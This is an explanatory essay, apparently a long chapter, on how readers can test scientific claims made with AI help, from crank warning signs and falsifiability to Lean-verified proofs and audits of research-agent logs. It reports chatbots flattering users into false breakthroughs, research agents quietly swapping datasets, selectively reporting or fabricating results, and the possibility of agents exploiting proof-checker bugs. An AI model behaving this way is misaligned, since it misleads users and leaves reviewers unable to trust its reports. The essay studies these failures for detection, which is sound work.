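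> After 22 years of working ALONE I can show that Einstien was wrong about gravity. Masses do not bend space. The chronoflux pushes them together. Relativity may predict the orbits but it never explains WHY things fall. My theory also joins the quantum to consciousness. The scientific establishment has conspired to keep it out of the journals, as the Inquisition did to Galileo. All I need is somebody to put it into equations.

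Suppose the author asks a language model to rewrite this in the style of a physics journal. The result might be:

> We propose a framework in which gravitational attraction arises from pressure gradients in a background field, the chronoflux, defined as the local density of temporal coherence. The framework recovers the Newtonian limit, is consistent with observed planetary orbits, and supplies a mechanism that general relativity lacks. We discuss implications for quantum measurement and theories of consciousness. Our results suggest a unified description of these phenomena and motivate observational tests.

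The scores below use Baez's points. They leave out his small penalties for false, vacuous and inconsistent statements, which readers would count differently.

| Item | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Starting credit | −5 | −5 |
| Opens with years of work, and stresses working alone | 20 | 0 |
| Two words in capitals | 10 | 0 |
| "Einstien" | 5 | 0 |
| Calls relativity misguided without good evidence | 10 | 0 |
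| New term without a proper definition | 10 | 10 |
| Complains that relativity gives no "why" or mechanism | 10 | 10 |
| Needs somebody else to supply the equations | 10 | 0 |
| Conspiracy by the establishment | 40 | 0 |
| Galileo and the Inquisition | 40 | 0 |
| No concrete testable predictions | 50 | 50 |
| **Total** | **200** | **65** |

The theory is no better, but its score has fallen by 135 points, 80 of them from removing the references to the conspiracy and Galileo. The new version still scores 65, but only if the reader is careful. "The local density of temporal coherence" is phrased like a definition but gives no way to measure the quantity, and the promise of tests in the last sentence doesn't name any. Someone who skimmed and accepted both would give the new version 5 points.

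The polished version also claims to recover a Newtonian limit, which the original never mentioned. A physicist can check this claim, because the paper ought to contain a derivation of Newton's law of gravity from the chronoflux. If the derivation is missing, that is a more serious fault than a misspelling.

### Signs that came with chatbots

The pseudonymous writer eggsyntax lists several newer signs in *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong for people who think they have made a discovery with a chatbot's help. One is that the chatbot has confirmed the breakthrough in a conversation of more than eight turns or with its memory of the user switched on. It may also have assured the user that he isn't crazy, or told him that his doubts show the idea is valid. The work often combines several fields and uses words such as "recursive",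 "fractal", "emergent" and "coherence". The user has usually published no peer-reviewed research in the area.

Most of this is visible only to the author, unless he mentions the chatbot's approval as Fortnow's commenter did, but the mixing of fields shows in the paper itself. *Looks Like it is Happening…* quotes a particle physicist on the first obviously AI-generated paper he noticed in his specialty, in late 2024. It had big claims next to trivialities, including a plot of a simple exponential curve, and standard equations from different parts of physics with nothing connecting them. Its authors had produced four such papers in a month, all in different fields. Plenty of good research also crosses fields, so the useful sign is the missing connection. A reader can pick two equations from different fields and look for the step that leads from one to the other. A reader can also compare the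 abstract with the conclusion, since Ginsparg observes that the conclusion of such a paper may never return to the claims in its abstract.

Another sign, which appears only in conversation, is that the author cannot explain the steps without the chatbot. In a comment on eggsyntax's post, Charlie Steiner suggests asking whether the author knows the state of the art. Someone who claims to advance particle physics should know the standard model and the mathematics it needs, or be only a few steps from learning whatever is missing. A call is a better test than an email, because the author can have a model write the email reply. A poor answer on a call may still come from nerves or from speaking a second language, and co-authors on sound papers often can't explain each other's parts.

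### A self-test for authors

The test that eggsyntax proposes has three steps. The first is to take the idea to a leading language model that has never discussed it, preferably from a new account and at least with memory and personalization off. The idea's author decides beforehand how much weight to give the answer, then attaches a document with the key information and evidence and pastes in a prompt for a 200-word summary and an assessment of whether the project is valid and novel, whether it is science, art or something else, and whether the mathematics is correct. The model is told that some people do interesting research with language models while others have fooled themselves, and it has to judge how far the project is one or the other. It also has to keep several hypotheses open, give each a probability and finish with an email to the author.

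The prompt omits the fact that the user is the author, to guard against sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with its user even when that makes it less accurate. For the same reason, eggsyntax warns against taking a bad review back to the original chatbot, which will probably explain it away, and against a long discussion with the new one, which may also start to agree with the user.

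Fortnow recommends a shorter version, which is to ask a reasoning model for a critical review. He says an author who can't convince an AI is unlikely to convince him. This works better for rejecting a paper than for accepting one, because a person can check any specific error the model finds. The model's approval proves little, since ChatGPT reportedly approved the work whose Coq theorem stated only "True".

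In the second step, the author states a specific, testable and quantitative hypothesis, designs an experiment that could disprove it, publicly registers its predictions and then runs the experiment. Steiner objects that much good science would fail this step, because researchers also make observations with no hypothesis in mind, build instruments, explain existing results, or propose experiments for others to run. He would rather ask whether the author has done the hard work of making the idea useful to other scientists, for example by comparing it quantitatively with the best current theory on existing data. eggsyntax accepts most of this but fears that people who have fooled themselves would seize on any exception. The post concedes that the step doesn't quite apply to pure mathematics.

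Each seems right for a different user. An author who tests his own idea too strictly loses some time, but a moderator who applied the same rule to other people's papers would turn away most of theoretical physics, so moderators should prefer Steiner's question.

An idea that survives goes on to the third step, a public write-up as short and simple as possible. It should link to the model's review, so that others can repeat it, and to the registered prediction, the raw data and the analysis. It should explain in one sentence why the result matters. In an addendum, eggsyntax says it is also a mistake to dismiss an idea because a language model helped with it.

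### False alarms

Even the crudest signs, such as a paper not being written in TeX, can be wrong. Aaronson named David Deutsch and Lov Grover, two pioneers of quantum computing, as people who wrote breakthrough papers without TeX, and a commenter added the topologist Cliff Taubes. Readers can also disagree about whether a paper shows the subtler signs. In 2002 three Indian computer scientists published a correct and fast method for telling whether a number is prime. One commenter thought their paper showed three of Aaronson's signs: no new idea, little use of earlier work and techniques too weak for the problem. Aaronson disagreed because he had seen a big new idea in the paper when he first read it.

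He also worried about failing to recognize another Ramanujan. In 1913 Srinivasa Ramanujan, a clerk in Madras without a degree, sent the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy pages of theorems with hardly any proofs. Ramanujan worked in isolation and cited little, and some of his claims about prime numbers were wrong. Hardy took him seriously because the letter contained so much to check. He recognized some of the formulas, proved others with effort, and was completely baffled by a few.

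Alfred Wegener, a meteorologist, argued in 1912 that the continents move, and most geologists rejected the idea for about half a century. Their main objection was sound, because the forces he proposed were far too weak, but evidence from the sea floor later showed that the continents had moved. A bad mechanism is therefore a reason to doubt a claim, but it doesn't refute the observations behind it.

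A stranger's claim to have solved a famous problem used to be a strong sign of a crank. It still often accompanies bad work, but it can now also lead readers to dismiss sound work done by AI. Woit reports that the mathematician Daniel Litt found worthless machine-written papers on the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, including four from a single month. But Aaronson, in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, reports that an internal OpenAI model solved ten more significant open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

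These successes weaken two more of the signs. Aaronson reasoned that if standard manipulations could solve a famous problem, somebody would have solved it already. His argument depends on how many combinations people have had time to try, and an AI can try many more. A commenter on Fortnow's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) suggested that the shortest proof that P and NP differ might combine three or four areas of mathematics that no single person has mastered. Almost everyone would find such a mixture of fields suspicious. Fortnow's reason for doubting new proofs holds up better. He knows of no viable approach to the problem, so he can ask any author, human or machine, how the argument handles algorithms that work in ways nobody has imagined.

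### What to read first

Aaronson used his ten tests only to decide whether a paper deserved his time. He warned that a paper can fail several of them and be right, or pass them all and be wrong. A moderator with 200 submissions can reasonably use the tests the same way, first reading the papers that state a checkable result and explain how they get past the known obstacles. She should reject a paper only for a fault in the paper itself, such as a missing derivation or a conflict with an established result, and not for its score on the tests.

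A clean score can't justify acceptance either. Kevin Zhou, a physicist who studies proposals for new particle detectors, wrote in a comment on Woit's post that AI-assisted papers can look reasonable at first glance but leave out the careful thought that would expose a mistake about the signal or the noise. Such papers need not contain a boast, a strange word or a grand theory, and only someone who understands the detector will notice what is missing.

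The graph isomorphism preprint that prompted Aaronson's list came from a serious mathematician. Aaronson didn't read it, and three of his commenters thought it looked good. László Babai, an expert on the problem, set everything else aside to study it. The claim turned out to be wrong, and its author withdrew it.

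## Asking what result would refute the claim

The chronoflux abstract still made no concrete prediction after a language model rewrote it. Baez's index penalizes that fault more heavily than any other. Karl Popper went further and made the possibility of refutation the mark of empirical science.

### What Popper required

On Popper's definition, a statement is falsifiable if it logically contradicts at least one possible report of an observation. "All swans are white" is falsifiable because it contradicts the report that a black swan is on the lake this morning. Nobody needs to have seen such a swan, or even be able to look for one, because the criterion concerns only how the two statements relate logically. "Somewhere there is a black swan" is not falsifiable, since no single report contradicts it. Popper asked for possible refutations instead of confirmations because one black swan can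 refute the claim that all swans are white, but no number of white swans can prove it.

One of Popper's main examples was the solar eclipse of 1919. Einstein's theory implied that starlight grazing the Sun would bend by about 1.75 seconds of arc, twice the figure from Newton's theory. The astronomer Arthur Eddington organized an expedition to the west coast of Africa to photograph stars near the Sun while the Moon covered it. The results agreed with Einstein's prediction, but they could have contradicted it. Popper saw no such risk in psychoanalysis. As Bárdos and Tuboly explain, he thought that Freud's followers could trace any behaviour to some unconscious motive, so nothing a patient did could count against the theory.

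Popper also required a theory's defenders to accept a refutation when it comes. He considered Marx's theory of history scientific in its original form, because it implied that revolution would begin where capitalism was most developed. When the revolution came in Russia instead, Marx's followers reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree, which in Popper's view made the theory unscientific.

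### Objections to the criterion

Astrology easily meets the logical requirement that some possible result would refute it. In 1985 the physicist Shawn Carlson published a blind test in which astrologers tried to match birth charts to the right one of three personality profiles. They expected to succeed at least half the time but managed about a third, no better than guessing. Hansson's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry cites several critics who say that most pseudosciences are similarly easy to refute and have been thoroughly refuted. Popper answered that defenders of a theory must also accept refutation, and that astrology is unscientific because astrologers carry on regardless. A reader can tell from a paper's text whether its claim could be refuted, but can check whether its author accepts refutation only if a test has already gone against the claim.

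People can also misapply the criterion to a good theory, since someone who calls a theory unfalsifiable may not know what it predicts. The criterion helped to defeat creationists in court in 1981, and the creationist Duane Gish then turned it against evolution, which he called so plastic that it could explain anything. Popper had unintentionally helped Gish by describing Darwinism as "a metaphysical research program", although Popper later accepted that natural selection was testable.

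The French physicist Pierre Duhem and the American philosopher W. V. Quine pointed out that a theory rarely predicts an observation without other assumptions, for example about the instruments. If theory T and assumptions A together imply observation O, and O does not occur, it follows only that T and A cannot both be true, so a defender of T can always avoid refutation by blaming A.

Someone who defends a theory by blaming another assumption is sometimes right. In the nineteenth century Uranus strayed from the path that astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory. They blamed the assumption that they knew all the planets, worked out where another would have to be, and found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury strayed too, they proposed a planet called Vulcan. Nobody found it, and the fault turned out to be in Newton's theory.

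Popper replied that scientists may add an assumption to save a theory only if it makes the theory more testable. Both planets met this condition, because astronomers knew where to look for them. Barnes's excuse about gas in the tube does not meet it unless he also says how to detect the gas. Lakatos later revised the criterion to judge a whole series of such repairs. When a paper explains away an awkward result, a reader can ask what else would have to be true if the explanation were correct, and whether anyone has checked.

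### When a prediction costs nothing

A language model can add a testable-looking prediction to any theory. In *What Proves You Wrong*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave four models 200 sets of related papers, mostly on machine learning. For each set, a model had to propose a hypothesis, a small experiment, a deciding measurement, and the results that would support or refute the hypothesis. Another model then compared the proposals in pairs. An audit of 180 of these comparisons found that the judging model had identified a difference in falsifiability in only 33, and that falsifiability was the sole deciding factor in only one.

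The proposals differed more in whether the experiment was small enough to run and whether the measurement would settle the question. Two proposals had nearly the same hypothesis, but one relied on an overall score that could rise for many reasons, while the other measured the particular effect. The AI judge and most of the human judges preferred the second. The instructions required a refuting result, so the study doesn't show how often models offer one unprompted. But an author can get one from a model just by asking, so a stated prediction is weak evidence that the author has thought the theory through.

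The reader has to check whether the prediction differs from those of rival theories. Suppose the chronoflux paper's author asks for a concrete test, and the model writes that light grazing the Sun will bend by 1.75 arcseconds. This prediction is precise, falsifiable and correct, but general relativity gives the same figure, so the result cannot favour the chronoflux. The philosopher Daniel Rothbart held that a theory deserves testing only if it explains what its rival successfully explains and has testable implications that contradict the rival's.

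If the author changes the figure to 1.80, the two theories disagree, but the prediction has already failed. Astronomers have measured the bending to better than a tenth of one percent, and 1.80 is almost 3% too high. A reader from outside the field may not know this, so it helps to look up the best existing measurement of whatever a paper predicts. The author might then claim a deviation "too small for present instruments", but unless he gives its size, he can say the same about every future instrument.

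Even if a new prediction has not yet failed, the test of it may be weak. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test severe if the claim would very probably have failed it had the claim been false. A claim gains support only by passing a severe test.

The psychologist Peter Wason devised a puzzle that shows how easily people choose weak tests. He told participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule and let them try other triples. Many guessed "even numbers going up by two" and tried triples such as 8, 10, 12, which also fitted. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Every triple that fits the guess also fits the rule, so only a triple that breaks the guess, such as 1, 2, 3, can show that the guess is wrong. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) uses similar games to test whether language models look for such cases.

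### Twenty tests and ten million formulas

A severe test stops being severe if the author can repeat it until it gives the answer he wants. Suppose a research agent compares a useless drug with a placebo on 20 independent outcomes, using the usual 5% level of significance. Each comparison has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing, so the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

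or 64%. If the agent used a level of 0.25%, one-twentieth of 5%, the chance would fall to about 5%. The number of comparisons is therefore one of the most useful facts a paper can contain.

An agent can also run a single comparison in many ways. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, had two agents analyze the same NHANES data on vitamin D and depression. They told one to find that people with more vitamin D were less depressed, and the other to find no association. Both agents had to use defensible methods but could choose whom to include, what to adjust for and how to construct the depression measure.

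Each agent reported the kind of result it was told to look for. The one looking for a link found that scores on a depression questionnaire fell by 0.045 points for every extra 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre of blood. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no link, was 0.0006, low enough to remain statistically significant after a correction for 80 tests. The agent looking for no link reported a p-value of 0.855.

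The estimates are compatible, although Fa and Culjak describe these conclusions as conflicting. The analysis that found no effect has a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.050 points to a rise of 0.060, which includes the other agent's estimate. That analysis would more likely than not have missed an effect that small, so its negative result is poor evidence that there is no effect. When a study reports a negative result, a reader should ask how large an effect would have to be for the study to detect it.

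The same arithmetic applies to formulas. The fine-structure constant sets the strength of the electromagnetic force, and its inverse is about 137.036. No accepted theory explains the number, which makes it a favourite of amateur theorists, some of whom now work with chatbots. Suppose a program builds formulas with seven slots and fills each slot with one of ten symbols, such as π or a small whole number. It can make ten million formulas. If their values are spread evenly from 0 to 1000, the number that fall within 0.0005 of 137.036, a range 0.001 wide, is about

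10,000,000 × 0.001 ÷ 1000 = 10

Real formulas would not be spread so evenly, but a search this large will usually produce some close matches by luck, so publishing one of them shows only that the author searched.

A closer match is not much better evidence. Physicists know the constant to about ten digits, and probably none of the ten formulas would match every digit, but a program that tried some 24 billion formulas would probably find one that did. A match would be more impressive if the author had derived the formula from a theory without using the measured value, or if the same theory also gave the right value for something else. Eddington argued that the constant's inverse had to be exactly 136, then revised his argument to add one when measurements came out closer to 137.

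### String theory and a particle nobody has found

In string theory, particles are tiny vibrating strings, and space has extra dimensions curled up too small to see. Critics have long complained that the theory allows so many shapes for these dimensions that it predicts nothing definite. In August 2026, the King's College London press release *String theory finally testable with power of AI* announced that scientists had "robustly proved" the critics wrong. One of the scientists, David Marsh, called rigorous falsification "the core of scientific experiment" and said physicists could finally apply it to string theory.

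The research is more modest than its announcement. In *Bayesian inference on Calabi–Yau moduli spaces and the axiverse*, Jain, Sheridan and colleagues (2025) asked what physicists could infer about the extra dimensions if they detected an axion, a hypothetical particle that may make up dark matter. Nobody has detected one, so the team simulated a detection. A relatively heavy axion would fit only some shapes of the extra dimensions. The press release calls these "only a subset", but they make up about 90% of the simple shapes the team studied for this purpose. Detecting such an axion would also narrow down the details within each shape, but a lighter one would reveal almost nothing about which shape is right.

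Either result could count against particular models, but neither would refute string theory. Physicists also proposed axions for reasons unrelated to strings, so finding one would do little to favour string theory over its rivals. The team fitted one shape to real cosmological data, but they had already chosen that shape because it could produce the kind of axion the data seem to favour. They left a formal comparison with standard cosmology to future work, and in their conclusion they claim only "tentative progress" towards comparing string theory with other theories.

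Woit (2026), in *HEP-TH and AI*, cited the press release as a case of AI "being used to scam the public" and as evidence that AI agents can produce physics papers for such promotion. Marsh replied in the comments that no agent had written the paper. The "AI" was machine learning, which the team had used to speed up statistical inference. The headline seems to have even less support than this suggests, because the simulated detections relied on an older random-sampling method. Marsh also said his critics had fallen for his "bait".

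Woit was wrong about how the team wrote the paper, but he was right to complain about the press release. Another commenter asked the better question of whether the data could test anything more than the specific model the team had fitted to them.

### Systems that design their own tests

Language models can also run tests. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built a system called POPPER for claims such as "this gene regulates that immune signal". One agent proposes a consequence that existing data could check, and a separate relevance check discards proposals that have little to do with the claim. Another agent then writes the code, runs the test and reports a p-value. The system converts each p-value, p, into a score called an e-value:

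e = κ × p^(κ − 1), where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1

The system multiplies the scores as it goes and declares the claim supported if the product reaches 10. In one example, with κ equal to ½, the first test had a p-value of 1 and scored 0.5. The second had a p-value of 0.0088 and scored 5.3, which brought the product to 2.7, and by the fourth test it had passed 10. When there is no real effect and the tests are valid, the product is at most 1 on average, so it reaches 10 in at most one such case in ten, even though the system decides after each test whether to run another. This removes the problem of the 20 outcomes, as long as the system counts every test it runs.

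In trials on three sets of claims, the false-positive rates were 10.3%, 8.2% and 8.5%, close to or below the 10% target. Without the relevance check, they rose to 13–34%. The system detected about 60% of the real effects. Nine computational biologists performed about as well on one set but took nearly ten times as long. The results depended heavily on the language model, and with a weaker one the false-positive rate on one set was 78%.

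Popper wanted scientists to try to refute their own claims. POPPER instead tries to refute the null hypothesis, that there is no effect, and treats success as support for the claim. If the product never reaches 10, the claim is unsupported but not refuted. The error rates also come from false claims that are easy to detect, which Huang and colleagues created by shuffling columns of data at random to destroy any association between them. In real data, two things often vary together because of a third, and these trials don't measure how often the system would mistake that for a real effect.

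Agents also choose the wrong statistical test. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) collects 425 problems from published research and teaching materials, each with a dataset and a hypothesis. On the harder ones, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, since superseded, reached the right conclusion 58% of the time. It also came close to the reference p-value only 31% of the time, although some of its other answers may have been defensible, since several methods can suit one problem. In one case it identified a few extreme values in a cancer dataset but still used a method that such values distort, and reported a strong association where a rank-based method found none.

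Fa and Culjak propose that every claim from an agent's analysis of existing data should come with the best attempt to refute it, and that reviewers should use agents to try to refute it too. They argue that authors could once excuse skipping such checks because they took time, but that an agent can now run them for almost nothing. The demand is reasonable, but an author can also have an agent produce refutation attempts that the claim was bound to survive, so the reader still has to ask whether each attempt could have succeeded.

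### Papers that need a different check

Popper intended his criterion for empirical claims, not for mathematics or logic. No observation can refute a theorem, so a reader has to look for a gap in the proof or for a counterexample.

Steiner objected to eggsyntax that exploratory research often starts without a hypothesis. If an author has searched genetic data for patterns, the reader should ask whether the paper presents those patterns as ideas for others to test, and whether there are fresh data to test them on. The data that suggested an idea cannot also test it, even if the author writes as though he had predicted the pattern.

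A review article mainly makes claims about other people's research. A reader can check whether a few of the works it cites support the sentences that cite them, then search for important studies the review leaves out.

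## Checking the proof, the code, the data and the references

Looking up a paper's citations, running its code, recalculating its numbers and repeating its experiment give the same results whether a professor, a crank or a chatbot wrote it. These checks take longer than scanning for warning signs, so it makes sense to begin with the quickest. A reader can first check whether the references exist and support the claims, then whether the code runs, then whether the numbers follow from the data, and finally whether an independent test gives the same result.

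### References that exist and support the claim

A hallucinated reference is a language model's citation of a work that does not exist. A reader can check for one by searching for the exact title in a library index or on the journal's website, then comparing the authors, year and page numbers. This takes a minute or two and requires no knowledge of the field. A wrong page number is usually the kind of slip people made long before chatbots. An invented title is more serious, because it shows nobody opened the work before citing it.

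Looking up only a few references often misses invented ones. Suppose 4 of a paper's 40 references are invented. A reader who looks up 5 at random has a 43% chance of finding at least one, and a reader who looks up 10 has a 70% chance. A short program can look up all 40, but it will also flag some genuine works that its index lacks, such as old books and theses, so a person still has to search for the references it flags.

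Research agents that take their citations from a database, as The AI Scientist does, should rarely invent a title, but they may still cite a real work for something it does not contain. For example, a study cited as showing an effect in patients may be about mice. The reader therefore has to open the two or three works on which the main claim depends and find the relevant passages. The reader should also check whether one of the cited works has already answered the paper's question.

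### What a proof checker checks

In mathematics, running the code can settle nearly everything, because a computer program can check every step of a proof. This is called formal verification, and the most popular system for it among mathematicians is a language called Lean. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took some 20 work-years because people had to translate the argument into code by hand. AI systems can now do the translating. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that was 13 million lines long and had taken 11 days to generate.

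A Lean file contains statements and their proofs, which a small program called the kernel checks. The kernel accepts a step only if a fixed set of logical rules allows it, regardless of how the author found the proof. An author can leave a gap by typing "sorry" in place of a step, which Lean then treats as an assumption. A one-line command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including any such gap. The list may include three standard axioms that The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes as harmless, but any other axiom needs an explanation.

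Lean checks whether a proof is valid, but not whether the statement proved is the one the author had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Stating it in Lean for "natural numbers" looks right but makes it false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake does little harm, because no proof of the false statement will compile. A mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove is more dangerous, because the proof compiles and the author has proved less than intended.

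Sometimes the code is about a different theorem from the paper's main result. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean files. Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code, and for around 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main results, but a reader who saw Lean code with a paper could easily assume it did.

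*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes an error that is harder to see. An AI system had translated a result about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals into Lean. The Lean statement passed a faithfulness check that translated it back into ordinary mathematics, but two of its assumptions contradicted each other, so any conclusion could be proved from them. The team now replaces the conclusion of each theorem with a meaningless one and runs the proof again. If it still compiles, the assumptions are probably contradictory. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) likewise finds that most defects in Lean test problems arise when the informal problem is translated into a formal statement.

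### The Riemann hypothesis

The mathematician Bernhard Riemann formulated his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for numbers greater than 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the zeta function to all complex numbers except 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Riemann's hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part ½. If so, the number of primes below a given number always stays close to its expected value.

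On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a four-page note announcing a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. Several of the older signs counted against it. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, points out that claimed proofs appear every year and almost all are wrong. This one came without a paper. Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument, so he would have failed the test of explaining the steps without the chatbot. A prose version drafted with Claude ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he chose not to publish it. Anthropic had also gone public the day before, although Alpöge rejected the cynical explanation of the timing. It counted in his favour that he was an established mathematician.

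Nobody had to weigh these signs against each other, because Alpöge had released the proof as Lean code, in 175,187 files with about 17 million lines. Volunteers began checking it at once. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that both the statement and the proof were correct. Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics, which human experts vet.

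| Question | How people answered it |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement the Riemann hypothesis? | Alpöge used Mathlib's existing definition, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same exported proof |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two programs compared the theorem with a separate file containing only the statement, and the two matched |
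| Does it use extra assumptions? | The list of axioms contains only the standard three |
| Is every step valid? | Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers accepted the proof |

The first question was easy here because the statement is short. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reproduces it. In ordinary language, the statement is that if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2(n + 1) for any n = 0, 1, 2, …, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is ½. The second condition excludes the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The third excludes the one point where the function has no finite value. A number theorist who trusts Mathlib's definition of ζ can confirm in a minute that this is the Riemann Hypothesis, without reading any of the 17 million lines.

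Other theorems are much harder to state. An AI system built by the company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully.

Several people repeated the Riemann checks. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that by 21 November every file had compiled on his university's computers and an independent checker had gone through the 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the theorems depend. His checks also covered the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a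 rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. It passed all of Rubinstein's checks the next day, including a five-hour run in which six kernels accepted it.

A long proof in ordinary prose takes much longer to check. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, mentions a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. He had shown it to other mathematicians months earlier, and they were still working through it when the Lean community finished checking Alpöge's 17 million lines.

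A claim to have used Lean is weak evidence until somebody runs these checks. In a *Zulip Chat Archive* thread among Lean users, another person defends an earlier "formalization" of the Riemann hypothesis. The author admits that the first version was rushed and more like a sketch, but says a rebuilt version has a proof where the first had only a definition, and adds no axioms or placeholders. Listing the axioms and reading the final statement would have revealed the sketch's problem in minutes.

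### Objections to the Lean proof

One critic argued that Alpöge's proof was hollow because it contained a trivially true predicate. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) rebuts this by pointing out that a proof may contain any number of useless steps, such as 5 = 2 + 3, and still be valid. If a sound kernel accepts a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that has no added assumptions, the hypothesis follows from Lean's axioms. The Coq file that Fortnow's commenter had offered failed because its final theorem was itself trivial.

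A better reason for doubt is that the kernel is software and can have bugs. Lean's developers published two accounts of such bugs in August 2026. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, says that AI agents have become very effective at finding them. An agent could in principle exploit a bug to get a false theorem accepted, but Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that he has not yet seen an agent try this unless asked. Even so, *The Lean Language Reference* classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately deceptive ones and recommends the strictest check for both. So the author's identity can affect how carefully people check a proof, but not what counts as passing.

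Using several checkers reduces the risk from an unnoticed bug, because the same bug would have to be in all of them. One of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, con-leche, comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is consistent. Lean's official kernel checked this proof about con-leche, and checkers that other people had written independently also accepted the Riemann proof. These checks help answer the concern that relying on con-leche may seem circular, since Claude wrote it, under Breitner's supervision.

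None of this explains why the hypothesis is true. According to Maier, nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the whole proof on 22 November. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but it relies on thirteen hypotheses it does not prove, for which he refers readers to the Lean code. Mathematicians want an explanation because they hope to use the ideas elsewhere, but a reader who only wants to know whether to believe the theorem doesn't need one.

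### What logs and code reveal

Most research has nothing like a kernel. Running the code for a machine learning paper shows that the program works, but not whether it produced the numbers in the paper or what else the author tried. A reader can find some errors by arithmetic alone. If 20 people each give a whole-number answer on a questionnaire, their average must be a multiple of 0.05, so a paper that reports an average of 3.47 contains a mistake. To check everything else, the reader needs the data, the code and preferably the logs, which record what the computer ran.

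Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how much of this a finished paper conceals. They gave two research agents, Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist, a task they had invented so that no language model could have seen it before. The agents had to build programs that learned a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting rows of coloured shapes. A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place.

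One experiment looked for data leakage, in which information from the test data gets into the training and inflates the score. In one version, the team randomly flipped 20% of the test answers, so a program that had learned the rule perfectly would score about 80%. A much higher score would show that it had seen the test answers. Neither agent had trained on the test data, but both sometimes made up their own dataset, or used only part of the one supplied, without mentioning it in the paper.

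Both agents also reported results selectively. Each used an internal score to decide which experiments to write up, and the score favoured experiments that did well on the test data even when their training or validation results were weak. Test data are supposed to show how a method performs on examples that played no part in developing it. Once an agent has used them to choose which experiment to report, that experiment's test result is too high, for the same reason that the best of 20 drug comparisons looks too good.

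Luo and colleagues then asked a language model to judge whether a study contained such faults. It was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code. A human expert might do better, and both agents are now old. But no reviewer can learn from a paper that the agent replaced the dataset if the paper doesn't mention it. The problem persists with newer agents, since most of the papers that Lee and colleagues tested failed the integrity check.

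*RIDAR* (2026) sorts these faults by comparing a paper's claims with the agent's records. Suppose a paper reports 84% accuracy as the average of five runs. If the logs contain no runs, the agent fabricated the result. If they contain five runs that average 79%, the agent misreported the result. If they contain five runs that average 84% on one small dataset, but the paper calls the method reliable in general, the claim is inflated. An auditing program makes these comparisons possible by keeping a ledger of the study's goal, the limits on how the agent may work, and all observed results, including those of failed and unfinished runs.

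A reader without logs can still compare the paper with its code. *Beyond the Text* (2026) presents a program that looks for the code that should support a paper's claims and then runs that code. A person can do the same for one important claim, for example by checking that the code uses the method the text describes.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) examines 24 research-agent systems and finds that 83% have public code, but only 38% have public execution records or random seeds, the numbers that let someone repeat a run exactly. For about two-thirds, the number of attempts and the method of choosing among them are also public. For most of these systems, then, a reader can run the code but can't compare the result with a record of the original run.

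Logs are not proof either, because an author who invents a result can also invent a log. A record the computer makes automatically is harder to fake than a log the agent writes itself. It also helps if someone outside the project can rerun part of the work and get the same numbers.

### Tests that somebody else runs

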